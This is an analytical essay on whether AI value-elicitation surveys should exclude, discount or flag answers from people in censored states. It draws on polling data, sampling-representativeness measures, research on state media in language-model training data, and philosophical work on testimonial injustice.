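# Does excluding or flagging survey respondents from closed societies silence their dissenters?

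## How global surveys on AI values handle answers from censored states

Value elicitation is the practice of asking people, by survey, dialogue or rating task, what values an AI system should follow. Companies and nonprofits do it so that a few developers don't decide for users everywhere how a chatbot talks about religion, authority or grief. A project normally combines the answers it counts into a single result, called the aggregate. If it recruits worldwide, some respondents will live in closed societies, which are countries whose governments censor public speech and punish open criticism, though exactly which countries qualify is disputed. Some of these respondents may hide what they think, and others may have heard only one side of a question. One camp would exclude their answers from the aggregate to keep propaganda from shaping AI systems. The other camp objects that this silences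 people who already can't speak freely at home. It worries most about dissenters, the residents of closed societies whose real views differ from those their government promotes, whether or not they say so.

A September 2026 poll by Gallup, the American polling firm, and Microsoft illustrates the problem. It involved interviews with at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries. Its main finding, according to *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), is that optimism about AI outweighs concern. *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* (Cave) reports that more than 90% of people polled in China and Vietnam expected AI mostly to improve daily life, while only 36% of Americans saw it as mostly helpful.

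Those two figures answer different questions. Gallup asked people who had heard of AI whether it would improve their own daily lives, and separately whether it would help or harm people in their country. The answers diverge: according to Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, majorities in 25 countries expected better daily lives, but majorities in only 18 expected a good effect on the country. The American 36% belongs to the question about the country. Punto Informatico's *Gli americani hanno paura dell'AI, ma la usano* gives the matching Chinese figure, 93%, and Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026) puts Vietnam at 91%. (Crónica takes the 36% to be the share of Americans who answered negatively. Cave and Punto Informatico both read it as the positive share.)

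A worldwide average can depend heavily on whether it includes such numbers. If the three countries are given equal weight, 73% of respondents expect AI to help their country. Without China and Vietnam, the figure is 36%. Gallup asked about expectations rather than values, but a project that asks whether an AI system should defer to the authorities will face the same choice about which countries to include.

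It would be a mistake to assume that the Chinese and Vietnamese figures are false. Cave reports that more than two-thirds of respondents in Nigeria, Israel and Singapore also expected AI to improve daily life. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, uses a different pollster, Ipsos, and finds that over 80% of respondents in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly. Censorship does not reliably produce positive answers either. Negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones in only three of Gallup's 37 countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) names them as the United States, Palestine and Egypt, and many people would consider Egypt a censored state. Still, agreement between Gallup and Ipsos about China does not show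 whether respondents were sincere, because someone who is careful with one interviewer will probably be careful with the next.

Survey answers from censored states may be called "unreliable" for two different reasons. Suppose a woman in Hanoi privately fears that AI will cost her her job, but tells the interviewer that it will help the country because that seems safe. This is preference falsification, the economist Timur Kuran's term for stating a view other than one's own because of social or political pressure. Her neighbour gives the same answer and means it, but he has read nothing about AI except official enthusiasm. His is a propaganda-shaped view, meaning one that is sincere but formed under one-sided information. A better survey might uncover what the woman thinks, but the neighbour has no other opinion to uncover. Anyone who wants to discard his answer has to explain why a sincere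 belief should count for less because of where it came from.

That explanation is less simple than it looks, because information shapes opinion everywhere. Husan Chahal of the National Bureau of Asian Research, whom Cave interviewed, observes that many governments, especially in Asia, present AI mainly as a tool of economic development. Gault points out that Americans have spent months hearing company insiders warn that AI could end all life on Earth. The difference is that Americans can also read rebuttals of what they hear. Much of the dispute is about how much that difference matters.

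*How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes test interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Interviewers probed how people understood the draft questions and learned, for example, that many feel hopeful and worried at once, which led Gallup to ask about each emotion separately. The account does not discuss respondents who understand a question but are afraid to answer it.

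### What a project can do with the answers

A project that doubts a group's answers has several courses open to it besides counting them like any others.

- It can drop them, leaving them out of the data altogether. Gallup would be doing this if it deleted its Vietnamese interviews before computing or publishing anything.
- It can discount them, counting them with less weight than others. Two Chinese answers might then move the average only as far as one American answer.
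- It can quarantine them, keeping them but barring them from the aggregate. The Chinese interviews would stay in an archive for researchers, while the worldwide average covered the remaining countries.
- It can flag them, attaching a warning about reliability. A note under the 93% might say that people in China risk punishment for criticising official policy.
- It can use separate reporting, which means publishing the group's results on their own, beside aggregates computed with and without them. For the three countries above, a reader would see 93% for China and 91% for Vietnam, then 73% with them and 36% without.

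Flagging answers from censored states doesn't determine whether they are included in the results, so a project can combine it with any method that keeps them. Quarantining and separate reporting are easy to confuse because both keep the answers and can produce an average without them. Separate reporting also gives readers the average that includes them, which shows how much the result changes.

"Silencing" a dissenter can mean several different wrongs. A project may never ask her, because no panel company operates where she lives or the questionnaire does not exist in her language. It may ask her but not count her answer, either by dropping it entirely or by quarantining it, which keeps it out of the aggregate. Or it may count her answer but let other people's answers drown it out.

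Drowning out gets less attention than the other two, and the Gallup figures show how severe it can be. If 93% of Chinese respondents gave the optimistic answer, then at most about 70 people in a sample of 1,000 gave any other, and some of those may have been unsure. If the 37 national samples are pooled, those 70 make up roughly 0.2% of everyone interviewed. Excluding China would remove all 1,000 answers, while including it would keep those 70 but add 930 on the other side. A dissenter who gave the official answer out of fear is worse off still, because counting her answer adds weight to the view she rejects. Whether counting everyone gives dissenters a voice therefore depends on how many of them say what they think and whether anyone publishes more than the average.

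### Who gets asked in the first place

All of these treatments require answers from closed societies. The project often has few, usually because of recruitment.

*Global Dialogues*, from the nonprofit research lab the Collective Intelligence Project, is probably the clearest attempt to find out what people around the world value. Its stated aim is to gather values, stories and preferences from around the globe and use them "to steer model development and AI policy". OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI safety institute were "committed audiences" for the lab's earlier public assemblies, which meant they promised to take the results into account. In each round of *Global Dialogues*, about 1,000 people join an online discussion, answer questions in their own words and vote on one another's statements.

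Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, recruits the respondents. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), Prolific's own case study, describes the method. Prolific groups countries into world regions and gives each region a share of places equal to its share of the world's population. For example, if 8.5% of people live in Southeast Asia, 8.5% of the places go there. It then balances the sample by country and sex where it has plenty of participants, but where people are harder to reach, it accepts anyone from any country in the region, first come, first served. When a region fills slowly, staff relaunch the study for the missing groups and redistribute the places left over.

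This is a sensible way to finish a survey in a week or two, but a region can meet its quota without any respondents from one of its countries. Banks does not list the hard-to-reach regions, but if Southeast Asia were one of them, Filipinos and Malaysians could fill every place before any Vietnamese respondent logged on. The questions also go out in only seven languages, which excludes people who read none of them.

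The project has a measure of how far its samples miss. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, score a sample from 0 to 1 against population figures from the United Nations and Pew Research Center. Hadfield works at the Collective Intelligence Project, so this is partly a self-assessment, though not a flattering one. The calculation divides the world into groups, for instance one group per country. If p is a group's share of the sample and q its share of the world's population, then

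GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|

with the sum running over all groups. Half the sum of the differences is the fraction of the sample that would have to move from one group to another to match the population exactly. A score of 0.6 therefore means that 40% of the sample sits in the wrong place.

Hadfield and Konya report these averages over seven rounds:

| Groups compared | Average score |
|---|---|
| Country, gender and age combined | 0.342 |
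| Country and urban or rural residence | 0.417 |
| Country and religion | 0.499 |
| Country alone | 0.597 |
| World region alone | 0.756 |
| Continent alone | 0.829 |
| Gender alone | 0.990 |

The lowest score is for groups so fine that even a perfectly allocated sample of 1,000 people could reach only 0.792, and Global Dialogues gets about 43% of the way to that maximum. The World Values Survey, a far larger academic project with about 57,600 respondents a wave, scores lower on the same measure, at 0.195, because it covers fewer countries. The gap between the scores for regions (0.756) and countries (0.597) is more relevant here. Such a gap would be expected from a design that fixes the regional totals but lets much of the mix within each region depend on who takes part.

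The scores don't show whether the shortfall falls on closed societies. China holds about 17% of the world's people, so a sample with no Chinese residents could score at most about 0.83 by country. Global Dialogues averages well below that, which could equally reflect few Chinese respondents or a shortage somewhere else, such as India. Vietnam holds a little over 1%, so losing every Vietnamese respondent would lower the score by about 0.01. A proportional sample of 1,000 would include around 170 people in China, fewer than 20 in Russia and about a dozen each in Iran and Vietnam. Hadfield and Konya do not give the actual numbers for those four countries, but the data are public, and a table of respondents by country would be an easy and useful addition to every round.

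Pollsters usually correct an unbalanced sample by weighting, which works as long as someone from each underrepresented group took part. Each respondent counts q/p times, where q is the group's share of the population and p is its share of the sample. If Vietnam should supply 12 respondents in 1,000 and supplies 3, each of the three counts four times, which restores Vietnam's correct share. The result is less precise, because one eccentric answer is also counted four times. When Hadfield and Konya allow for weighting by country, gender and age, a typical round of about 1,075 respondents has an effective sample size of only 189. If Vietnam supplies nobody, p is zero, so the weight is undefined and there are no answers to multiply. An analyst could substitute Thai respondents, but that would be a guess about Vietnamese opinion.

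The effective sample size of 189 also hides such gaps. Hadfield and Konya include only groups with at least one respondent when they calculate the loss from weighting, and they rescale the population shares to match. A country with no respondents therefore drops out of that calculation, though its absence does lower the index. Hadfield and Konya advise publishing both numbers, but for a different reason. The index treats a surplus and a shortage of respondents alike, while the effective sample size shows how much more a shortage reduces precision than a surplus does.

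Researchers could also use the index to discount closed societies without calling it discounting. Hadfield and Konya start from the principle that every person in the world counts equally, but they let researchers substitute other targets, such as weighting countries by AI capability or regulatory influence. A project could set a low target for closed societies, recruit few people there, and still earn an excellent score. Nobody appears to have done this, but a representativeness score is hard to interpret without knowing its target population.

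Hadfield and Konya note that a sample with a high score can still mislead if the people within each group are unusual, and Global Dialogues has a marked urban bias. People in a censored state who sign up with a foreign survey company may well be more educated, more mobile and better informed about the outside world than their neighbours. Dissenters could even be over-represented among them, but this is hard to know without asking respondents about their dissent, which is awkward to do.

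### When the list of countries decides

Other projects fix a short list of countries at the start, so they never set regional quotas. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe the Community Alignment dataset, which they built at Meta to help models serve "a diverse global population". It holds 233,319 comparisons in which people chose between chatbot responses. This rating task elicits people's values in a form closer to model training than any opinion poll. The participants live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

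Zhang and colleagues sampled carefully within those five countries. For a companion survey of 15,000 people, the pollster YouGov recruited participants to match each national population on age, gender, education and region. People in every country differed widely over whether they preferred traditional or secular responses. Neither the dataset nor the survey included residents of China, Russia, Iran or Vietnam. A Russian dissenter's answers are as absent from the dataset as if the team had dropped them, but because the team never collected them, nobody had to defend dropping them.

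Pew Research Center's 2026 work has a similar gap. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes its main survey on the subject, which spans 37 countries and finds pessimism about jobs and inequality. For a related analysis, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 13,696 adults in 12 places whether they trusted China, the United States and the European Union to regulate AI effectively. The places were Bangladesh, Chile, Colombia, Ghana, Malaysia, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Thailand, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. A median of 43% trusted China, but Pew did not ask the people who live under Chinese regulation.

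The choice of countries can also change the aggregate result for the same question. When Pew asked it in a different set of 25 countries in 2025, the median share trusting China was 27%, 16 points lower than in 2026, according to Stanford HAI's summary of the 2025 results. The median for the European Union was 53%, against 34% in 2026. Some people may have changed their minds between the surveys, but the 2026 list consists mostly of middle-income countries, where Pew finds warmer views of China, so the choice of countries probably accounts for much of the difference in trust in China. The concern that counting closed societies would distort a global figure therefore applies to the choice of countries in any survey.

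A footnote in Stanford HAI's report says that Ipsos supplied its Chinese data for 2025 but that the data "may not appear in their published reports". The footnote gives no reason, so an outsider can't tell whether the cause is doubts about reliability, a contractual matter or an editorial habit. If it is doubts about reliability, leaving the data out would be close to quarantining them, but without an announcement that would let people challenge the decision.

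Vague reporting of this kind is common. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviews 44 papers on public surveys about AI. Fourteen claimed representative samples, and the papers used the term so inconsistently that the review describes an "illusion of representation". It lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose products and strategies are influenced by public surveys, citing exercises from 2023. It also points out that if the questions intimidate a group into staying away, weighting the results afterwards does not correct for that group's absence. This problem is especially serious in a police state.

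Neither Banks, nor Hadfield and Konya, nor Lau and Nugroho report a rule against respondents from censored states. This is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because a project can leave out a country without announcing it, and a panel company can make that decision for a client. The exclusions visible in these projects have ordinary causes. Prolific has few participants in some countries, and Meta and Pew worked from lists of countries. A critic of these exclusions would have to start with the panel supplier's coverage and the list of countries, since there is no stated policy on closed societies to object to.

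## The case for dropping or discounting those answers

The case for excluding respondents from closed societies is nonetheless serious. It rests on four arguments, some of which would justify dropping answers, while others justify only giving them less weight or improving the questionnaire.

Each argument for exclusion is a reconstruction that adds a step about survey respondents to published findings. The researchers who supply most of the evidence don't argue for exclusion. The political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts come closest, but they write about the text that AI systems learn from and call for more research on it. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang (2024) even points to "alignment assemblies", in which ordinary citizens deliberate about AI, as an early experiment in democratic governance.

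### Contamination

People read aggregate survey results as a record of what the public values. Governments of closed societies push public expression towards a single view by deleting some opinions and promoting others. If that pressure also affects survey answers, a worldwide result that includes them reflects the views those governments promote as well as what people value.

The claim about public expression has good support. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) argue that censorship and propaganda make the text that language models learn from more homogeneous, and that this can influence AI built in democracies. Yang gives encyclopedias as an example. China bans Wikipedia, and the government-backed alternative, Baidu Baike, has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese-language Wikipedia. More than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland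 China, so a developer who wants Chinese text has few other sources.

The most thorough test is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which reports six linked studies. The researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They searched for long stretches of the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset of web pages. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter that blocked those sites would miss most of them.

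To test whether such text changes a model, the team further trained Llama 2 13b, a small model from Meta, on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers to Chinese questions about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and random Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect.

Commercial systems lean the same way. The team put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language, and had nine research assistants choose the answer in each unlabelled pair that was more favourable to the Chinese government. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance.

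Waight and colleagues then looked at 37 countries that each contain at least 70% of the speakers of some language, including Vietnam and Finland. They asked four commercial models 4,941 questions about those countries' politics, in the local language and in English. The local-language answer favoured a country's government more often where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, and the team concedes that it can't know how closely its training experiment imitates what companies do. The companies have since retired those models, but the team found the same pattern when it repeated the audit with GPT-5.5 over 38 countries, as it reports in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for Good Authority.

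A separate experiment had more mixed results. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 39 questions about each of the leaders of 197 states, in English and Mandarin, and scored approval from −1 to +1. Authoritarian leaders scored higher in Mandarin with all eight models, rising on average from −0.08 in English to +0.08 in Mandarin with the Chinese model Qwen3. But democratic leaders also scored higher in Mandarin with six of the eight (from 0.11 to 0.20 with Qwen3), and they still scored higher than authoritarian leaders with every model. Part of the shift is therefore a general tendency to rate leaders more favourably in Mandarin. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest state-aligned content or translation effects as possible causes.

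This problem carries over only partly to surveys. A government can publish as much text as it likes, and web-scraped datasets will absorb it in bulk. In a survey, each person answers once and the project sets the number of places, so a state could flood it only by enrolling its own people as respondents. That is conceivable, since a hundred organised participants would fill most of China's places in a proportional sample of 1,000. Waight and colleagues have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence language models, but they expect future attempts. Governments would have the same reason to interfere with a survey that steers AI systems. The project can guard against planted respondents by checking who signs up, without dropping the country.

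Self-censorship on social media carries over to surveys, since someone who watches her words online has reason to watch them with an interviewer too. Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, describes the data problem as one of citizens' "strategic behavior under repression", which leaves less useful information in what they write. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary on censorship similarly argues that the more a government suppresses dissent, the fewer examples of it exist for machines to learn from.

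Yang's own experiment also suggests that a larger sample won't help. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes how Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored their political sensitivity with a real model from a Chinese social media company. Training on more censored posts barely improved detection of sensitive material, but adding posts by Chinese-language Twitter users improved it a good deal. By analogy, another 5,000 interviews in China under the same conditions would shrink the margin of error without making respondents more candid.

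How contaminated the answers are probably depends on the question. In the CulturaX study, documents about football and the weather matched official writing at about the overall rate, far below the rates for documents about most leaders and institutions. If survey answers follow the same pattern, there is reason to distrust answers about whether a chatbot should obey the authorities, but perhaps not answers about how it should talk to a grieving widow.

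The F-scale results from Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues complicate this. The F-scale is a 1950s questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes, and all eight models they tested scored higher on it in Mandarin, four of them by a statistically significant margin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agreement that the young need "strict discipline" and determination to fight for family and country rose from 2.67 to 4.00 on a six-point scale. But many people value discipline without ever having read a government script, so the experiment can't separate the effect of propaganda from that of older social attitudes.

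The best objection to the contamination argument is that a sincere belief belongs to the person who holds it, even if an institution taught it to them. Waight and colleagues expect companies, interest groups and religious denominations to be able to influence models much as state media do, and in a small side study of vaccine schedules they found signs that public health agencies already do. A project that excluded every answer with an institutional source would have to exclude those of devout Catholics. A defender of exclusion can reply that those Catholics hear opposing views more freely than people under censorship do. That is a fair reason to doubt that a belief formed under censorship would survive open debate, but people may still sincerely hold it.

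Dropping the answers would also leave the training text unchanged. A developer who discards Chinese residents' answers must rely on what the model learned about Chinese opinion from the web, where official wording is especially common in text about politics.

It is still reasonable to discount answers to questions on which the government has a known position. A project that can't tell whether those answers are sincere may distort its result by counting them, or ignore sincere respondents by dropping them. Giving the answers less weight limits the damage from either mistake. To justify dropping them, the project would need reason to think that nearly all of them were scripted.

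### Letting the government speak in a dissenter's name

Exclusion might also be in the dissenters' own interest. The woman in Hanoi who hid her fear of AI from the interviewer is worse off if her answer is counted, because the project then reports the government's view as hers. Courts throw out forced confessions, and people don't regard this as silencing the accused. By the same reasoning, dropping her answer doesn't silence her.

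This argument is also a reconstruction, although parts of it exist in print. Waight and colleagues worry that language models "launder" official rhetoric, because the user no longer sees where it came from. A survey could launder it more thoroughly, since it attributes the official line to the public. A developer who reads that 91% of Vietnamese respondents are optimistic about AI cannot tell how many said so because they felt obliged to.

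Farrell notes that the Weibo posts record what Chinese citizens are prepared to say in public after decades of censorship. Authoritarian governments know that this can differ from what people think, he adds, and quietly run opinion polls that only officials read. A government that commissions such polls evidently doesn't take public praise at face value, but it must also think that people under its rule will tell a pollster something useful.

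The forced-confession argument covers only people who hide their views out of fear. *Authoritarian Data Politics in Singapore* (2026) summarises Roberts's account of censorship, in which fear works only on people who know that the government means to repress them. A government can also make information harder to reach or flood the public with its own narrative, and both methods can work without anyone noticing. The woman's neighbour, whose view was shaped by propaganda, said what he thinks, so a case for discarding his answer can't rest on the claim that he would want it discarded.

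Dropping a country from a survey moves the overall result towards what its dissenters prefer whenever their compatriots' answers lean further towards the official view than answers from other countries do. That would be true even if every respondent were honest. A Texan who favours strict gun control would like the national figures better if pollsters left Texas out, but this doesn't entitle her to have it left out. The argument for dropping a country for its dissenters' sake therefore has to rest on coercion alone, and researchers usually can't tell which answers were coerced.

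Not all dissenters keep quiet. If some of the few Chinese respondents who withheld the optimistic answer from Gallup were taking a risk, a project that drops the whole sample discards their honest answers to avoid misrepresenting people who hid their views. Asking respondents whether they want to be counted wouldn't solve this, because anyone too frightened to answer the original question honestly would be too frightened to answer that one honestly.

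Where almost every dissenter conceals her view, the coercion argument supports dropping the answers. It doesn't support discounting them, since a forced confession doesn't become acceptable evidence at half weight. Where fewer dissenters conceal their views, the argument mainly supports asking in better ways, by letting people answer in private and offering "prefer not to say" as an ordinary option, so that a frightened person doesn't have to either endorse the government or contradict it. How often people conceal their views has to be measured, and it probably varies by country and topic.

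### The comparison with official statistics

Distrust of figures from autocracies is an established position in economics. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared the growth that governments report with satellite records of night-time light, which rises with real economic activity and is hard for a statistics office to fake. He asked whether the same increase in light goes with a larger increase in reported GDP under authoritarian governments.

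Autocracies overstate yearly economic growth by about 35%, reporting 2.7% when true growth is 2%, according to a Becker Friedman Institute research summary covering 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. The gap is wider where governments have more incentive to exaggerate or face weaker constraints, and differences in economic structure or level of development don't explain it.

Extending this to surveys is again a reconstruction. The argument is that if economists mark down growth figures from places without a free press or an opposition, pollsters should be just as wary of opinion figures from those places. The analogy is weak in several respects, though it sounds like common sense.

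Governments compile GDP figures and have a direct interest in how they look, whereas survey answers come from private people responding to a polling company. A government may still influence what those people say.

Martinez also had something to check the official figures against. Suppose that v is the share of people who really hold the official view and f is the fraction of everyone else who pretend to hold it. If nobody pretends in the other direction, the share r who give the official answer is

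r = v + f(1 − v)

The survey measures only r. Gallup's 93% for China would result if 93% of people were sincerely optimistic and nobody pretended. It would also result if 65% were optimistic and four in five of the others pretended, or if 30% were optimistic and nine in ten of the others pretended. All three explanations fit the figure equally well. Martinez could get round the equivalent problem because satellites gave him a second measurement, but there is no such measurement of whether people think a chatbot should defer to officials. Survey researchers can estimate f indirectly, for example with a list experiment, which estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without any one of them revealing it. But these methods still rely on what respondents are willing to tell a researcher.

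Even a perfect estimate of f wouldn't justify discounting a country by giving it less weight. An economist who accepts Martinez's average would replace a reported 2.7% with 2%, but would still count the country at its full size when adding up the world economy. Halving the weight of Chinese respondents leaves the Chinese figure at 93% and only reduces China's effect on the overall result.

Statisticians give less weight to imprecise measurements, but only when all the measurements are of the same thing. If two thermometers hang in one room, it makes sense to rely more on the better one. But if the kitchen thermometer is faulty, a good one in the bedroom won't show how warm the kitchen is. Similarly, a good survey of Swedes doesn't show what Vietnamese people want.

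So the GDP comparison supports correcting answers where an independent check exists, and looking for such checks where none exists. It offers very little support for dropping them. It also suggests that the size of any correction should depend on how much the government cares about the question, because Martinez found more exaggeration where the incentive was stronger.

### The danger of being asked

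The last argument is that a researcher shouldn't expose people to a serious risk for a benefit that goes mostly to others. This applies even if their answers are true. Asking someone under surveillance for a political opinion may create a record that her government could obtain, and she may never use the AI system that her answer helps to shape. A careful researcher might decide not to ask.

This argument is also a reconstruction, and the evidence for it is indirect. Yang says that citizens of authoritarian states may fear punishment for sharing content critical of the regime, but he is writing about online posts. A survey answer has a much smaller audience, which probably makes it safer. But a panel company has to know enough about its participants to pay them, and an interviewer who visits a home knows the address. People who collect the data can be in danger too. The Becker Friedman Institute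 says the Soviet Union executed the civil servants in charge of its 1937 census because the findings were unsatisfactory. That is an extreme case from another era, but a project that hires local interviewers should consider what might happen to them if the results embarrass the government.

A duty of care applies to whom a project interviews and what it asks them, but it gives no reason to leave completed answers out of the aggregate. Once a respondent has told an interviewer what she thinks, she has already taken most of the risk, and if the project drops her answer, she took it for nothing. The project can protect her by deleting identifying details while still counting her answer.

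One objection is that adults in closed societies know their own risks better than a survey designer in California. They judge every day what they can safely say and to whom, and many questions about AI, such as Gallup's on whether it will improve daily life, are harmless almost anywhere. This objection is persuasive when participants understand who is asking and where their answers will go. It is weaker when a company recruits them for a few dollars and describes the study in two lines, or when the consent form doesn't mention that the data will be public.

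For most topics, the duty of care calls for better questions and safer handling. Researchers can remove items that require an opinion of a named leader, let people skip any question, and collect no more personal detail than they need. If they can't offer those protections, they shouldn't recruit in that country, and they should disclose that they left it out when they publish the results.

Open-ended answers could also help censors. In Yang's experiment, uncensored writing by Chinese speakers made the censorship model more accurate, and the Carnegie Endowment suggests that authoritarian governments might use posts on X or Facebook for the same purpose. *Global Dialogues* publishes open-ended answers. The danger is probably small, because a few hundred survey answers would add little to millions of social media posts, but a project could easily reduce it by publishing the percentages and restricting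 access to the written answers.

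## The case that exclusion takes a voice from people who have none at home

Opponents of exclusion see a survey as a way for people to be heard, while supporters see it mainly as a measuring instrument. In *The Citizen as Respondent*, his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, Verba (1996) starts from the principle that a democratic government should give equal consideration to every citizen's needs and preferences. Officials can only consider what they hear about, so citizens have to tell them by voting, writing letters, giving money or protesting, and some people are much better equipped to do this than others. In the American survey that Verba draws on, about 90% of people with advanced education and professional jobs planned meetings and gave presentations, compared with around 5% of workers with a high school education and lower-status jobs. Officials therefore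 hear disproportionately from the well educated and the well off.

A sample survey corrects some of this, because the pollster seeks people out instead of waiting for them to speak up. Respondents need no money or connections, and random selection gives every citizen the same chance of taking part. Verba compares Americans on AFDC, then the main cash welfare programme for poor families, with Social Security recipients. The AFDC recipients were more than twice as likely to report serious trouble meeting basic needs, yet three times as many Social Security recipients had been politically active about their programme. Only a survey revealed that the welfare recipients were quiet because they lacked resources.

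Verba doesn't think every silence needs this remedy. It matters to him whether people are silent by choice or because something stops them. Abortion accounted for 58% of the political activity of its committed opponents, against 11% for committed supporters of abortion rights. He accepts that officials should pay extra attention to the side that cares more.

Closed societies often restrict political activity. Verba was writing about a country with few legal obstacles to it, so applying his argument to Vietnam or Iran goes beyond what he claimed, but his reasoning seems to apply there with more force. An American whom pollsters overlook can still vote or write to a newspaper. The woman in Hanoi who privately fears for her job has no competitive election to vote in, and a critical letter might get her into trouble. If a survey is the only time a stranger asks what she thinks, she loses more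 by being excluded than the American would.

Surveys also weaken people's claims to speak for others. Verba mentions polls in which half of Cuban Americans disagreed with a prominent lobby that wanted to isolate Cuba. A government that censors its critics has far more power than any lobby to present itself as the voice of its people, and without answers from residents a developer has little evidence to check its claims against.

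Verba argues that surveys equalise voices because answering one requires almost nothing of people. But in a closed society an honest answer may take courage, which is probably spread at least as unevenly as money. If only the bold answer frankly, the survey brings back some of the inequality it was supposed to remove. Verba also sees limits to surveys in America, because pollsters choose the questions and the answers partly repeat what people have heard from officials and the media. Still, he thinks that people know their own needs and values better than anyone else does, and that their values are fairly stable, which is encouraging for a project that asks about values rather than policy.

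### Not being asked, and not being believed

Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, uses that term for cases in which prejudice lowers the credibility a listener gives a speaker. She is most concerned with prejudice about the speaker's social identity. Her main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where Tom Robinson, a black man in 1930s Alabama, is accused of rape. The evidence shows that the attacker led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the white jurors can't bring themselves to believe him. They wrong him as someone who has knowledge to give, and also reach a false conclusion about what happened.

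Prejudice can silence people before they speak. Medina (2013), in *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities*, quotes Fricker's observation that some groups tend "simply not to be asked for information in the first place". Fricker gives an example in a later lecture, *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*. In 1993 a white gang murdered Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager, near a London bus stop. His friend Duwayne Brooks saw the attack and knew where to start looking for the killers. According to the official inquiry, the only senior officer present before the ambulance came didn't try to find out from Brooks what had happened, and nobody suggested taking him to search the area. This failure was an injustice to Brooks and lost the police evidence they needed.

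A survey that never recruits in Iran may look much the same to an Iranian, but whether it is the same wrong depends on the reason. Fricker doesn't count innocent or even careless mistakes as testimonial injustice, because a listener who makes them isn't treating the speaker with contempt. By that test, Prolific's thin coverage of some countries and Meta's list of five are testimonial injustices only if someone chose them out of prejudice.

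Projects can also collect people's answers without listening to them. Medina explains that Fricker distinguishes an informant, who tells you something, from a mere source of information, from whom you gather it. A doctor treats a patient as an informant when she asks where it hurts, and as a source of information when she takes his temperature. Quarantining resembles taking a temperature because researchers can study the archived Chinese interviews to learn what censorship does to people, but nobody acts on what those people asked for. Fricker doesn't consider this wrong in itself, as long as the same people get a proper hearing at other times, but respondents in a closed society may not get one.

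Medina thinks that being an informant isn't enough either, since an equal partner also gets to ask questions and interpret the answers. Ordinary polls don't meet that standard for any respondent. *Global Dialogues* comes somewhat closer because its participants vote on one another's statements.

### What the government does and what the survey adds

Kristie Dotson, a philosopher who works on Black feminist thought, separates two kinds of silencing in *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011). Testimonial quieting happens "when an audience fails to identify a speaker as a knower", a definition quoted in a Feminist Wire interview with her. Testimonial smothering happens when speakers cut their own testimony down to what the audience has shown it can properly take in. *Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts* applies the idea to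 women who don't tell healthcare staff about domestic abuse, even though the staff might be able to help.

Dotson sets three conditions for smothering: what the speaker would say is risky, her audience has shown her that it can't properly understand what she would say, and this inability comes, or seems to come, from a harmful kind of ignorance. Someone who censors herself in a police state meets the first condition. The other two fit less well. Officials may punish her criticism because they understand it, and the interviewer, whom she doesn't fear, might listen fairly. The government therefore causes something closely related to smothering, in which the speaker holds back because of who might overhear.

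With that adjustment, Dotson's distinction can be used to state the charge precisely. The government frightens a dissenter into withholding part of what she thinks. The project then discards or gives less weight to what she does share, because of the country she lives in. This is close to quieting, since the project no longer treats her as someone who knows her own values. The charge is most serious when she refused to hold back, because then only the project keeps her from being fully heard.

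How well "quieting" fits depends on why researchers doubt the answer. Luzzi notes in *Testimonial Injustice Without Credibility Deficit (or Excess)* that, for Fricker, a speaker's trustworthiness consists of sincerity and competence. Researchers who suspect the woman in Hanoi of hiding her opinion doubt her sincerity, but they can still regard her as the best authority on what she thinks. If they discard her neighbour's answer because he has read only enthusiastic official accounts, they accept his sincerity but doubt his competence to judge. That is much closer to what Dotson describes, so the charge of quieting applies more strongly to excluding people for believing propaganda than to excluding them for being afraid.

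### The people a system affects

While Fricker and Dotson are concerned with people's standing as speakers, the all-affected principle from democratic theory concerns their stake in the outcome. It holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. People who live downstream of a planned dam, for example, have a claim to be consulted even if the dam is in another country. Likewise, if a survey helps decide how a chatbot discusses religion or authority, people in Vietnam who use that chatbot have as good a claim to take part as Canadians do.

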